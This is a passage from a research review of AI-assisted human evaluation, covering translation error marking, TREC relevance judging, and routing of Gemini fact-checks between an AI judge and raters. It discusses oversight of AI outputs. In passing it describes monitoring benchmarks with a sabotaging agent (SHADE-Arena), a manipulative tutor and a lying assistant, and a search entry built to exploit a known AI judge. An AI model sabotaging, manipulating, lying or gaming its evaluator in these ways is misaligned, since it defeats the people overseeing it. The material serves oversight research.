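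Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GEMBA, a system based on GPT-4, mark translation errors first. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks and chose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. GEMBA tends to mark too many errors rather than too few, because deleting a false alarm is quicker than searching for a missed error. The test used English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one set by human translators.

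The paper's most prominent result is a drop in the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds. But the time per translated segment, usually about a sentence, fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, or about 10%. The two results differ because the assisted translations ended up with more than three times as many marks (1.63 per segment compared with 0.45), and GEMBA supplied most of them. A developer who wants a detailed list of errors may value the extra marks, but one who only needs scores saves just about 10% of the annotators' time.

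Assisted annotators were more consistent. Zouhar and colleagues repeated the assisted evaluation with a second group of translators and asked about 30% of annotators to redo their work two months later. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of scores.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotators, scores they chose | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same annotator two months later, scores they chose | 0.22 | 0.49 |
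| Different annotators, scores calculated from the marks | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last row shows the largest gain for different annotators, mainly because both groups started with the same marks. Zouhar and colleagues argue that automation bias can't explain why annotators' scores were stable, since GEMBA suggested no scores. But seeing the same marks before scoring may still influence annotators in the same way. Average scores fell from 81.8 to 76.7 with suggestions, possibly because the marks drew attention to faults.

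Assisted scores had a correlation of 0.29 with an earlier, separate human evaluation of the same translations, compared with 0.24 for unassisted scores. This comparison is more informative than consistency. The suggestions don't seem to have made the scores less accurate, and may have improved them slightly. But the earlier evaluation was already public, and Zouhar and colleagues can't rule out that GPT-4 was trained on it.

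They also tested whether annotators accepted the marks without checking them. Annotators made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't gradually stop checking. In a second test, some translations contained planted nonsense that the AI had left unmarked, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Annotators with suggestions marked the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those without. But they scored the damaged translation below the intact one less often, 76% of the time compared with 86% for those without suggestions.

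Seeing the AI fail made annotators somewhat more cautious. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after.

GEMBA found no errors in 24% of segments, and in 88% of those the annotators added none. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that GEMBA misses few errors. But annotators overlooked 29% of the planted nonsense, so some of these segments probably contain ordinary errors that both GEMBA and the annotators missed. Those errors may not matter much for ranking translation systems, because leaving out the segments where GEMBA found no errors changed the order of only one pair of systems. Leaving them out would also save almost a quarter of the budget.

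A bias towards particular systems would matter more. GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and so did the assisted annotators. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a warning and suggest using two different models to mark errors.

### Ranking search systems at TREC

Rankings are also the main purpose of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991. Research teams run their search systems on the same queries, and people judge whether the results are relevant. For a typical part of the conference, the judging takes about six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024).

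In 2024, the organisers of a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them, compared four degrees of human involvement:

1. People judged the passages without AI help.
2. An AI judge called UMBRELA filtered the passages, and people judged those that remained.
3. People corrected labels that UMBRELA had drafted.
4. UMBRELA labelled everything.

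The organisers measured how closely each ranking of search systems matched the ranking from human labels, using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems in the opposite order).

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. UMBRELA's own labels reached 0.89, which means that about 5% or 6% of pairs were ordered differently. Adding people to filter or correct its labels did not appear to improve the match, so the organisers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human labels. They also found that people generally applied stricter standards than UMBRELA, whose labels more often relied on inferences that people considered unwarranted.

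Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute that conclusion. They point out that a high tau is easy to achieve when some systems are much worse than others. Researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and the rankings from the two kinds of label agreed much less for the top 20 systems. Tau was 0.51 for that group, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order.

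Some of this disagreement may be noise. People had judged only 27 queries without help, so the human ranking of similar systems is uncertain. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge this but argue that uncertain evidence can't justify replacing people.

Their second objection is that a team can exploit a known AI judge. They describe an entry designed to do this, which collected results from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o choose among them. It ranked 5th using UMBRELA's labels and 28th using human labels.

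Using an AI judge to order results can make a search system better, so it isn't necessarily cheating. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. The systems improved according to human labels, but UMBRELA became much worse at identifying the best system.

| Systems compared | Tau for original results | Tau after rearranging |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
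| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones. The inflated scores are clear evidence of circularity. The fall in tau is harder to interpret, because the rearranged systems had become so similar that any judge would struggle to rank them. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 also existed before the simulation.

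*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned of circular evaluation. It suggested that the problem might be avoidable if the judge was too expensive to use for searching, but noted that this protection fails if a team uses the judge only to reorder a few results, as in the simulation.

Soboroff, who works at NIST, argues more generally that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task that a search system performs, so scoring a system against an AI model's labels measures how closely the system resembles that model. Suppose 10 passages are relevant to a query, and the AI judge picks 8 of them plus 2 irrelevant ones. A system that returned exactly the 10 relevant passages would score 80%, while one that returned the judge's 10 picks would score 100%.

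Soboroff accepts that human labels impose a ceiling too, but he considers human judgement the right standard for tools that serve people. His argument establishes which system gets a perfect score, but not how often an AI judge puts two systems well below that ceiling in the wrong order. That depends on whether the judge's errors favour one of them, which we can check only against human labels.

Soboroff would still let AI models do some of the work, such as checking annotators' labels for mistakes. The model shouldn't simply propose a different label, though, since people tend to trust computers too much. He also accepts AI labels as rough training data. He accepts labels from a model trained on human judgements for the same queries too, because that model has more information about relevance than the systems it evaluates.

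### Correcting labels for citations

The 2024 track also tested suggested labels on a different question, whether a cited passage gives full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators who worked alone on 22 topics with annotators who saw GPT-4o's label on 14 others. Annotators gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when working alone and 72% when they saw its label first.

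The average scores moved much less. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as a half, the published totals give these averages:

| | People | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worked alone | 53% | 64% | 11 points |
| People saw GPT-4o's label | 56% | 65% | 9 points |

Annotators who saw the labels agreed with GPT-4o more often but were still much stricter than the model. The comparison is approximate because the two conditions covered different topics.

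In a study of cases where people and GPT-4o disagreed, Thakur and colleagues then had an independent person judge 537 pairs of sentences and passages again. Such a check is needed to tell anchoring from correction. This person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original annotators. In one comparison, Cohen's kappa was 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for the annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some annotators who followed GPT-4o's suggestions may therefore have been right to do so. But 0.27 is weak agreement, and one person's opinion doesn't settle which labels were correct.

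GPT-4o's leniency affected the ranking of systems relatively little, since tau between its scores and human scores was above 0.79. An AI judge can therefore score systems about 10 points too high and still put most of them in the same order as people do.

### A different role for AI in 2025

In the track's next edition, people still judged relevance, and AI was used at an earlier stage. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 long queries, each covering several subjects. One was about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business and training.

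The grading task was decomposed into subtopics. Two OpenAI models drafted a list of up to 10 subtopics for each query, and people reviewed and edited it. Human assessors then graded each passage mainly by how many subtopics it covered, giving a 2 for one subtopic, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more.

Anchoring can still occur in this arrangement, when reviewers check the draft. If the draft leaves out an important subtopic and they don't notice, every assessor will undervalue passages about it. But checking 105 short lists for omissions is much less work than checking thousands of passage labels, and the assessors never see an AI's opinion of a particular passage.

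A new task instead tested AI judges, with teams submitting automatic relevance labels for comparison with human ones. The organisers also entered UMBRELA, in a version that NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) describes as a majority vote over several variants. The comparison makes an AI judge's errors measurable, which is impossible when its own labels are the reference.

### Why suggestions save time on some tasks

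A suggestion saves time only if checking it is quicker than making the judgement from scratch:

time saved = time to judge from scratch − time to check the suggestion − (chance that it is wrong × time to correct it).

Suppose an annotator takes 50 seconds to judge a translation without suggestions. With suggested error marks, checking takes 35 seconds, and correcting bad marks takes another 20 seconds in 40% of cases. The average is then 35 + 0.4 × 20 = 43 seconds, so the suggestions save 7 seconds per translation. If checking took 45 seconds, they would add 3 seconds.

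Marked translation errors are fairly quick to check because each mark points to particular words. The annotator still has to read the whole translation for errors that the AI missed, which helps explain why the measured saving was only 10%. A suggested theme saves even less. The annotator has to read the suggestion as well as the quote, and still has to consider the other 19 themes because more than one can be correct.

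Whether a question has one correct answer affects anchoring more than it affects speed. A translator can reject a suggested error mark because the German word is correct, but an annotator who sees the label "getting back to normal" suggested for an ambiguous quote may have no comparable reason to reject it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative labels might reduce anchoring. Some researchers show raters two or three candidate answers instead of one.

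The harm from anchoring depends on how the evaluator uses the labels. If individual labels matter, for example when each one decides whether an answer gets blocked, every wrong suggestion that an annotator accepts does harm. If the labels are used to rank systems, a shift that affects all systems equally doesn't matter, so suggestions that lower every translation score by 5 points leave the order unchanged. But if two systems are 2 points apart and the suggestions favour the weaker one by 3, the order reverses, and hiring more annotators who see the same suggestions won't correct it. An evaluator can check for this by having people label a random sample of each system's outputs without suggestions. If the difference between assisted and unassisted scores is about the same for every system, the suggestions probably haven't changed the ranking.

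## Fact-checking Gemini's sentences with routing and AI-found evidence

An evaluator can try to reduce anchoring by showing raters the AI's evidence but not its verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences from Gemini. They also used routing, so their study shows how assistance works on the items where the AI is least confident.

Sophie Bridgers, who co-led the study, explained in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, why it used fact-checking. The task is already hard for people, and its answers are less subjective than preferences. The raters were also worse at it than the AI, and the AI was worse than expert fact-checkers. The study could therefore imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves, while still having experts who can judge who is right.

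### The sentences, the AI judge and the raters

The 1,918 sentences come from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference. Jain and colleagues dropped any sentence that any of the three thought needed no checking, so the set is tidier than ordinary chatbot output.

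The AI judge is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. Like SAFE, it splits a sentence into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It then selects the most relevant quotes, and a script checks that they are verbatim. The judge cites these quotes in a short explanation of whether each claim is accurate. It rates the sentence accurate only if every claim is.

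On average, 33 of the judge's 50 attempts per sentence passed a format check. The majority answer among those became the verdict, and its share of them was the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 attempts ended in "inaccurate", that was the verdict, with a confidence of 0.61. Confidence couldn't fall below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

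The raters were paid participants recruited through Prolific, with no special training in fact-checking beyond a short tutorial and a quiz. They could search the web themselves. If they answered that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, this counted as an error. The AI always had to give a verdict, so the scoring slightly favoured it.

### What routing gained

In the first wave of the study, raters judged every sentence without help. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote and doesn't explain the difference, but that figure is also lower than the AI's.

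Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority vote. This combination was right 89.3% of the time. It sent only 280 sentences to people, 14.6% of the total. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, which accounts for the gain:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) / 1,918 = 30 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The accuracies on the other sentences follow from the totals:

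| | 1,638 sentences the AI kept | 280 sentences sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 92.3% | 60.5% |
| Majority of raters | 82.2% | 71.3% |

The uncertain sentences were harder for people too, but their accuracy fell by only 11 points (16 with the appendix's figure), while the AI's fell by 32. Routing worked because of this difference. It couldn't correct mistakes the AI was confident about, though. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, 125 were on sentences it judged itself, so even if people had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

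Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the highest combined accuracies on the same sentences they used to score it. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. The reported gain is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the significance test (p = 0.012) doesn't correct for the search over thresholds.

The gain probably isn't just luck in choosing the threshold, because routing at a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI. The AI also doesn't seem to have been unlucky on the 280 sentences. A calibrated judge should be right on 50–62% of items with confidence between 0.50 and 0.62, and the AI was near the top of that range. Ratings from a later wave also produced a gain at the same threshold, but they covered the same sentences, so nobody has yet tested the threshold on new ones.

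### Ten groups of raters

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether AI assistance made people more accurate on the sentences routed to them. The AI was less accurate than unassisted raters on these sentences, so its help could easily have made raters less accurate.

Each rater belonged to one of ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without AI assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. All nine also saw warnings that the material could be misleading. In the table, "higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from the unassisted group. The figures are for individual raters' judgments of the 280 sentences, not majority votes.

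| Raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% | 73.3% (higher) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
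| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict (two groups) | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower | No clear change |
| Debate between two AI outputs | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

One of the two groups that saw reasoning without a verdict apparently also saw the confidence score. The 45% is an estimate from that group's other two figures. A caption in the paper puts the unassisted group at 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but only 67.3% fits that group's results on the two kinds of sentence.

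Raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence relied on it too much. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters who worked alone. Showing only the verdict reduced their performance less, possibly because they had no argument to persuade them.

In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. The bonus seemed to raise unassisted raters' accuracy on those sentences from 61% to 67%.

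### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

Routing replaces the AI's verdict with a person's on all 280 sentences. This corrects some of the AI's errors but also replaces some right verdicts with wrong ones. The rates above imply roughly these numbers if one rater judges each sentence:

| Raters saw | AI errors corrected | Right verdicts lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 68 | 49 | 19 |
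| Search results and evidence | 71 | 35 | 36 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Evidence helped almost entirely by keeping raters from overturning the AI's correct verdicts. Raters with evidence corrected about as many AI errors as raters without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts prevented even more of these wrong reversals, but it also led raters to accept about 18 AI errors they would otherwise have caught. Showing all three may still have been slightly better than no help, because over-reliance lowers accuracy only when the AI is wrong, and the AI was right on 60% of these sentences.

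An example in the paper suggests how evidence can leave room for disagreement. The judge checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It accepts the claim because, according to its summary, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. But one of the quotes it selected gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, and 5 mg is only an eighth of the daily requirement. A rater who sees only the quotes has to resolve this conflict, while one who reads the summary may never notice it. The verdict is probably right, but a summary could hide a real error in the same way.

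The quotes can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, since the AI may have found the right page and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotes were misleading, so the results don't show how raters cope with bad evidence.

Evidence also seems to limit the harm from explanations in some settings. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and could open two documents beside it. Participants accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance.

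The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Warren and colleagues showed every group the verdict, so there could have been some over-reliance in all of them. They also found that 83% of participants in the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% in the other two groups. Adding explanations to evidence may therefore lead fewer people to check the evidence.

The advantage of evidence over other kinds of help is less certain than the harm from verdicts with reasoning. Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but Jain and colleagues compared nine forms with the unassisted group, and a Bonferroni correction would require p to be below about 0.006. The harm from verdicts with reasoning when the AI was wrong would meet that threshold (p < 0.001). Evidence was significantly better than only two of the other forms,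 debate and a verdict with confidence.

The lack of significant harm from evidence also doesn't rule out a small loss. In the test with bonuses, the advantage of evidence shrank to 3.5 points (72.4% compared with 68.9%), which could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues still consider evidence promising, partly because raters in their study corrected fewer AI errors when they saw suggested answers.

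### One-turn debate

Debate is meant to reduce over-reliance by giving the rater an argument against each claim. In the debate group, raters saw two versions of the AI's full output without confidence scores. One argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, but neither responded to the other.

This prevented over-reliance, but raters gained nothing when the AI was right. Their accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of the ten groups, although the difference from unassisted raters could be due to chance. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other form of help. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

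An earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), had a similar result. It suggested that debate might work only if each side can point out flaws in the other's argument. But a follow-up that Jain and colleagues cite found that a second turn didn't help either.

Longer debates have done better when the debaters knew more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after two people debated for an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 74% after a single adviser argued for one answer. When AI models argued instead, debate had no advantage (78% compared with 80% for a single adviser). In the Gemini study, raters could search the web themselves, so the AI had less private knowledge that a debate could reveal.

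The choice of judge may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate strengthened whichever belief the researchers had given the model beforehand, right or wrong. The weak result for one-turn debate is therefore poor evidence of how well longer debates with human judges would work.

### Better evidence or better raters?

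The study reached its highest accuracy by combining routing with evidence. The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran an extra round in which 264 people saw the search results and evidence. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first wave. Routing sentences to this group raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

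This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the assisted raters came later and many had already practised. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part in the extra round. In a third wave with the same pool, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Practice could explain this improvement, though some of it may also reflect weaker raters dropping out.

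| | Single raters on the 280 sentences | Routing with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no help | – | 89.3% |
| Second wave, no help | 67.3% | – |
| Second wave, evidence | 73.3% | – |
| Extra round, evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | No clear change from no help | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | No clear change from no help | 89.3% |
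| Third wave, the same with confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

By the third wave, unassisted raters were almost as accurate individually as the assisted raters in the extra round. The extra round's majority vote used more ratings per sentence (up to 5.5 on average, compared with 3.6), which could explain much of its remaining lead.

The fairest way to test the effect of evidence is to compare groups from the same wave. In the second wave, evidence made single raters 6 points more accurate on the 280 sentences, which equals about 0.9 points over the whole set. In the third wave, it raised the combined accuracy by 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The 2-point difference between the headline results therefore probably overstates what evidence contributed. The gain from routing is better supported, because it appeared with both the less practised and the more practised raters.

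Practised raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, the most complete form of help, were right 70.0% of the time on the 280 sentences, 4 points less than those without help. The version without confidence also scored lower when combined with routing, but its effect on single raters could be chance. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, assistance tended to bring gains where people were better than the AI. Here the most complete help lowered people's accuracy even though they were almost 14 points better than the AI.

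Assistance without routing didn't beat the AI. When assisted raters in the third wave judged every sentence, they did better than unassisted raters but worse than the AI alone. Similarly, the contractors who worked with CriticGPT covered no more serious faults than CriticGPT alone. Routing avoids this problem by leaving people out of the cases where the AI is confident and usually right.

Jain and colleagues also tried different thresholds for each kind of help. The best threshold was never above 0.75, and the highest accuracy was nearly the same with evidence (90.7%) as without it (90.4%). Using one form of help for the least certain sentences and another for moderately certain ones brought no further gain.

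An evaluator would need to repeat these tests whenever the AI or the raters change. This judge ran on a model from 2024, and people may do better than a stronger model on fewer sentences. On a related task, answering factual questions from the FACTS Search benchmark, Xu and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5-mini was 86.7% accurate and people were 69.4% accurate.

### How many hours of rating the gain required

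Routing to people takes much less human time than having them judge everything. In the first wave, raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average:

all sentences: 1,918 × 5.5 / 25.2 ≈ 419 hours

routed sentences: 280 × 5.5 / 25.2 ≈ 61 hours.

Routing therefore cut rating time by 85% and improved accuracy. It got 30 more sentences right than the AI alone, using about two hours of human work for each additional correct sentence.

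The 61-hour estimate is probably too low, because the first wave's speed is an average over all sentences and the routed ones are harder. Raters were much slower in later waves, averaging 14.2 ratings an hour in the second wave, 14.8 in the extra round and 13.0 in the third. Harder sentences can't be the only reason, since the third wave covered the whole set again. Every form of help slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them most. The time estimates in the table use the rating speed from each approach's own wave.

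| | Ratings per sentence | Rater-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 87.7% |
| People judge everything, first wave | 5.5 | 419 | 80.6% |
| Routing, first wave | 5.5 | 61 | 89.3% |
| Routing, third wave, single raters | 1 | 22 | 89.7% |
| Routing, third wave, majority vote | 3.6 | 78 | 90.3% |
| Routing with evidence, extra round | 5.5 | 104 | 91.3% |

The third-wave times may overstate how long unassisted raters took, because the reported speed also includes three groups that had assistance. Even so, one practised rater per sentence provided most of the gain. Going from one rating per sentence to 3.6 added about 56 hours and got roughly 12 more sentences right, or nearly 5 hours per additional correct sentence.

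These estimates cover only the raters' time. The AI also made 50 attempts at each sentence, almost 96,000 in all, with web searches in each. The trained fact-checkers made at least three judgements per sentence to produce the reference labels. Someone evaluating new material would need reference labels for only some of the sentences, to choose a threshold and check that people still do better than the AI below it.

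## Nine datasets on which routing, two suggested answers and subtasks were compared

In the Gemini study, routing worked because people did better than the AI on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Xu and colleagues, whose deception-detection results came up earlier, tested whether this holds for other kinds of question. They tried routing and two forms of assistance on nine datasets, using one AI model and raters from one recruitment pool. Routing gained almost nothing, and neither form of assistance clearly beat the AI alone.

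### The questions, the model and the raters

The nine datasets contain 1,886 items. Xu and colleagues dropped one dataset, SimpleQA Verified, from the routing tests because the AI was right on 98.3% of its questions. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to rescale confidence scores and choose thresholds, and measured accuracy on the other 952. The table covers those 952 items and uses the majority vote of up to three raters.

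| Dataset | Task | Test items | People right | AI right | Items only people got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that need searching | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 11 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 16 |
| BIG-Bench | Logic, humour and other reasoning | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 9 |
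| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 5 |
| Hidden Agenda | Detecting a manipulative AI tutor | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 7 |
| SHADE-Arena | Detecting sabotage by an AI agent | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 14 |
| Web of Lies | Detecting a lying AI assistant | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 7 |
| All | | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 85 |

Raters judged an AI's behaviour in only the last three datasets, where they read a transcript and said whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. The other six are ordinary question-answering tests, so they show whether people and AI know different things rather than how well either evaluates AI outputs.

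The labels for the deception datasets are also imperfect. A SHADE-Arena transcript counts as deceptive only if the agent completed its secret task, so a judge gets no credit for noticing a failed attempt at sabotage. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, found a transcript in which the agent did leak data as the AI judge had described, but the judge's answer was counted as wrong because of the label.

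The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times and gave its confidence each time. Its final answer was the most common one, and its final confidence was the average over the attempts that gave that answer. For questions without fixed options, Xu and colleagues first grouped answers that meant the same thing.

The 420 raters were lay people from Prolific with experience of AI-related tasks. They earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per item. They could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. "Unassisted" therefore means only that they worked without the help that Xu and colleagues designed.

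### Four routing rules

All four rules choose between the human and the AI answer, but they use confidence differently:

- One threshold: use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below T.
- Two thresholds: use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the human confidence is above another.
- Threshold plus comparison: use the human answer if the AI's confidence is below T and no higher than the human confidence.
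- Comparison alone: use whichever answer has the higher confidence, with ties going to the human.

The invented items below show how the rules differ. The AI confidence threshold is 0.6 throughout, and the human confidence threshold is 0.5.

| AI confidence | Human confidence | One threshold | Two thresholds | Threshold plus comparison | Comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | Human | Human | Human | Human |
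| 0.30 | 0.40 | Human | AI | Human | Human |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | Human | Human | AI | AI |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | AI | AI | AI | Human |

The rules also differ in how much human time they need. With one threshold, the evaluator knows which items need a person before asking anyone. The next two rules need human answers for the same items but then discard some of those answers. Comparison alone needs a human answer to every item, so it saves no human time. Xu and colleagues report this rule only for the items where the AI was least confident.

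### Why routing gained only four items

The best routers were right on 69.3% of test items (660), compared with 68.9% (656) for the AI alone. Three of the four extra items came from FACTS Search, the dataset most like the Gemini fact-checking task, and one came from GPQA.

A gain this small could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their test had a 5.4% probability of detecting a true effect of 0.4 points, barely above its 5% false-positive rate. They had planned for a gain like the 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues found, which would have required about 1,500 items. They collected enough, but set aside 40% and had only 952 left for the test. They also discovered that they had broken ties inconsistently on 14 items, more than three times the number of items gained, and left the correction for a later version of the paper.

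The AI's 19-point lead is one reason for the small gain. People were right and the AI wrong on 85 items (8.9%), while the reverse was true on 266 (27.9%). Sending items to people at random would therefore replace about three right AI answers for every error it corrected. An oracle router, which always chooses a right answer when either the person or the AI has one, would have reached 77.8% accuracy, so the best routers captured less than 5% of the possible gain.

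The AI was also less confident on items that neither it nor people got right (0.52 on average) than on items that only people got right (0.65), so a low threshold tends to send people questions that they can't answer either. The two-threshold router used the human answer on only 9 of the 85 items where people could have corrected the AI. Since its net gain was four, it must also have replaced five right AI answers. Even a threshold chosen with full knowledge of the test results would have reached only 69.5%.

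Routing missed the most potential gains in deception detection. These tasks account for 19% of the test items but 33% (28 of 85) of those that only people got right, and the best routers gained nothing on them. The AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance on these tasks, largely because it was often confidently wrong on SHADE-Arena.

Confidence looked much better across eight datasets combined, where the best AUROC on a set of 191 items was 0.81. But combining datasets can raise the AUROC even when confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within any of them. For example, a model might give every answer in an easy dataset a confidence of 0.9 and get 90 out of 100 right, then give every answer in a hard dataset a confidence of 0.3 and get 30 out of 100 right. The combined AUROC would be 0.81, but the scores wouldn't help a developer find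 errors within either dataset, so they would be no use for monitoring one kind of task.

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating AUROC within each dataset. They used many of the same items but a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, and trained an add-on to predict whether the model's answer was right. The add-on's AUROC averaged 0.73 on SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, compared with 0.62 for checking how often five answers agreed. Other signals may therefore be useful for deception tasks, even though GPT-5-mini's confidence was not.

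The content of a question might also help with routing. In Hidden Agenda, people caught tutors who gradually coaxed users into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, people caught familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI caught wrong amounts in routine payments. Shi and colleagues later turned such patterns into routing instructions for a language model, but on average this router did no better than the AI alone.

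Routing also needed far more human work to set up than to use. At three minutes per answer and three answers per item, the 634 items used to choose thresholds took about 95 hours. The routers used human answers on at most 7% of test items, or about 10 hours of work.

### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues tested assistance on the items where the AI was least confident, the bottom 10% of each dataset (20% for BIG-Bench). This left 122 test items. People were no better than the AI even on these items, unlike in the Gemini study. Their majority vote was right on 43, and the AI was right on 46.

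In top-2 assistance, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, then gave their own answer. The model could search the web and run code while preparing its suggestions. A second answer could help raters notice when the first is wrong.

| | Single raters | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| People with two suggestions | 38.3% | 38.5% |
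| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Single raters improved by almost 10 points and finished 0.6 points ahead of the AI, a lead of less than one item out of 122. With a majority vote, the lead was exactly one item, and people got only four more items right with suggestions than alone.

All four extra right answers came from deception detection, where the majority was right on 9 of 17 items without suggestions and 13 with them. On the other 105 items, it was right on 34 either way. A question about whether an assistant is suspicious has only two answers, so raters who saw both would have read an argument for each side, much like the one-turn debate in the Gemini study. But the model may not always have given both, since Xu and colleagues list five deception items with two wrong suggestions, which should be impossible if one was "yes" and the other "no".

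Suggestions helped mainly where the AI's own answer was right. On those items, single raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The two gains differ by about 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14, so that difference is also uncertain.

Even the small gain on items where the AI was wrong doesn't show that raters recognized bad advice. On those items, raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in 22% of those cases, which was possible because the second suggestion could be right when the AI's main answer was wrong. These correct suggestions account for more than half of the raters' right answers on these items. Raters who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but they may have been more capable or had easier questions.

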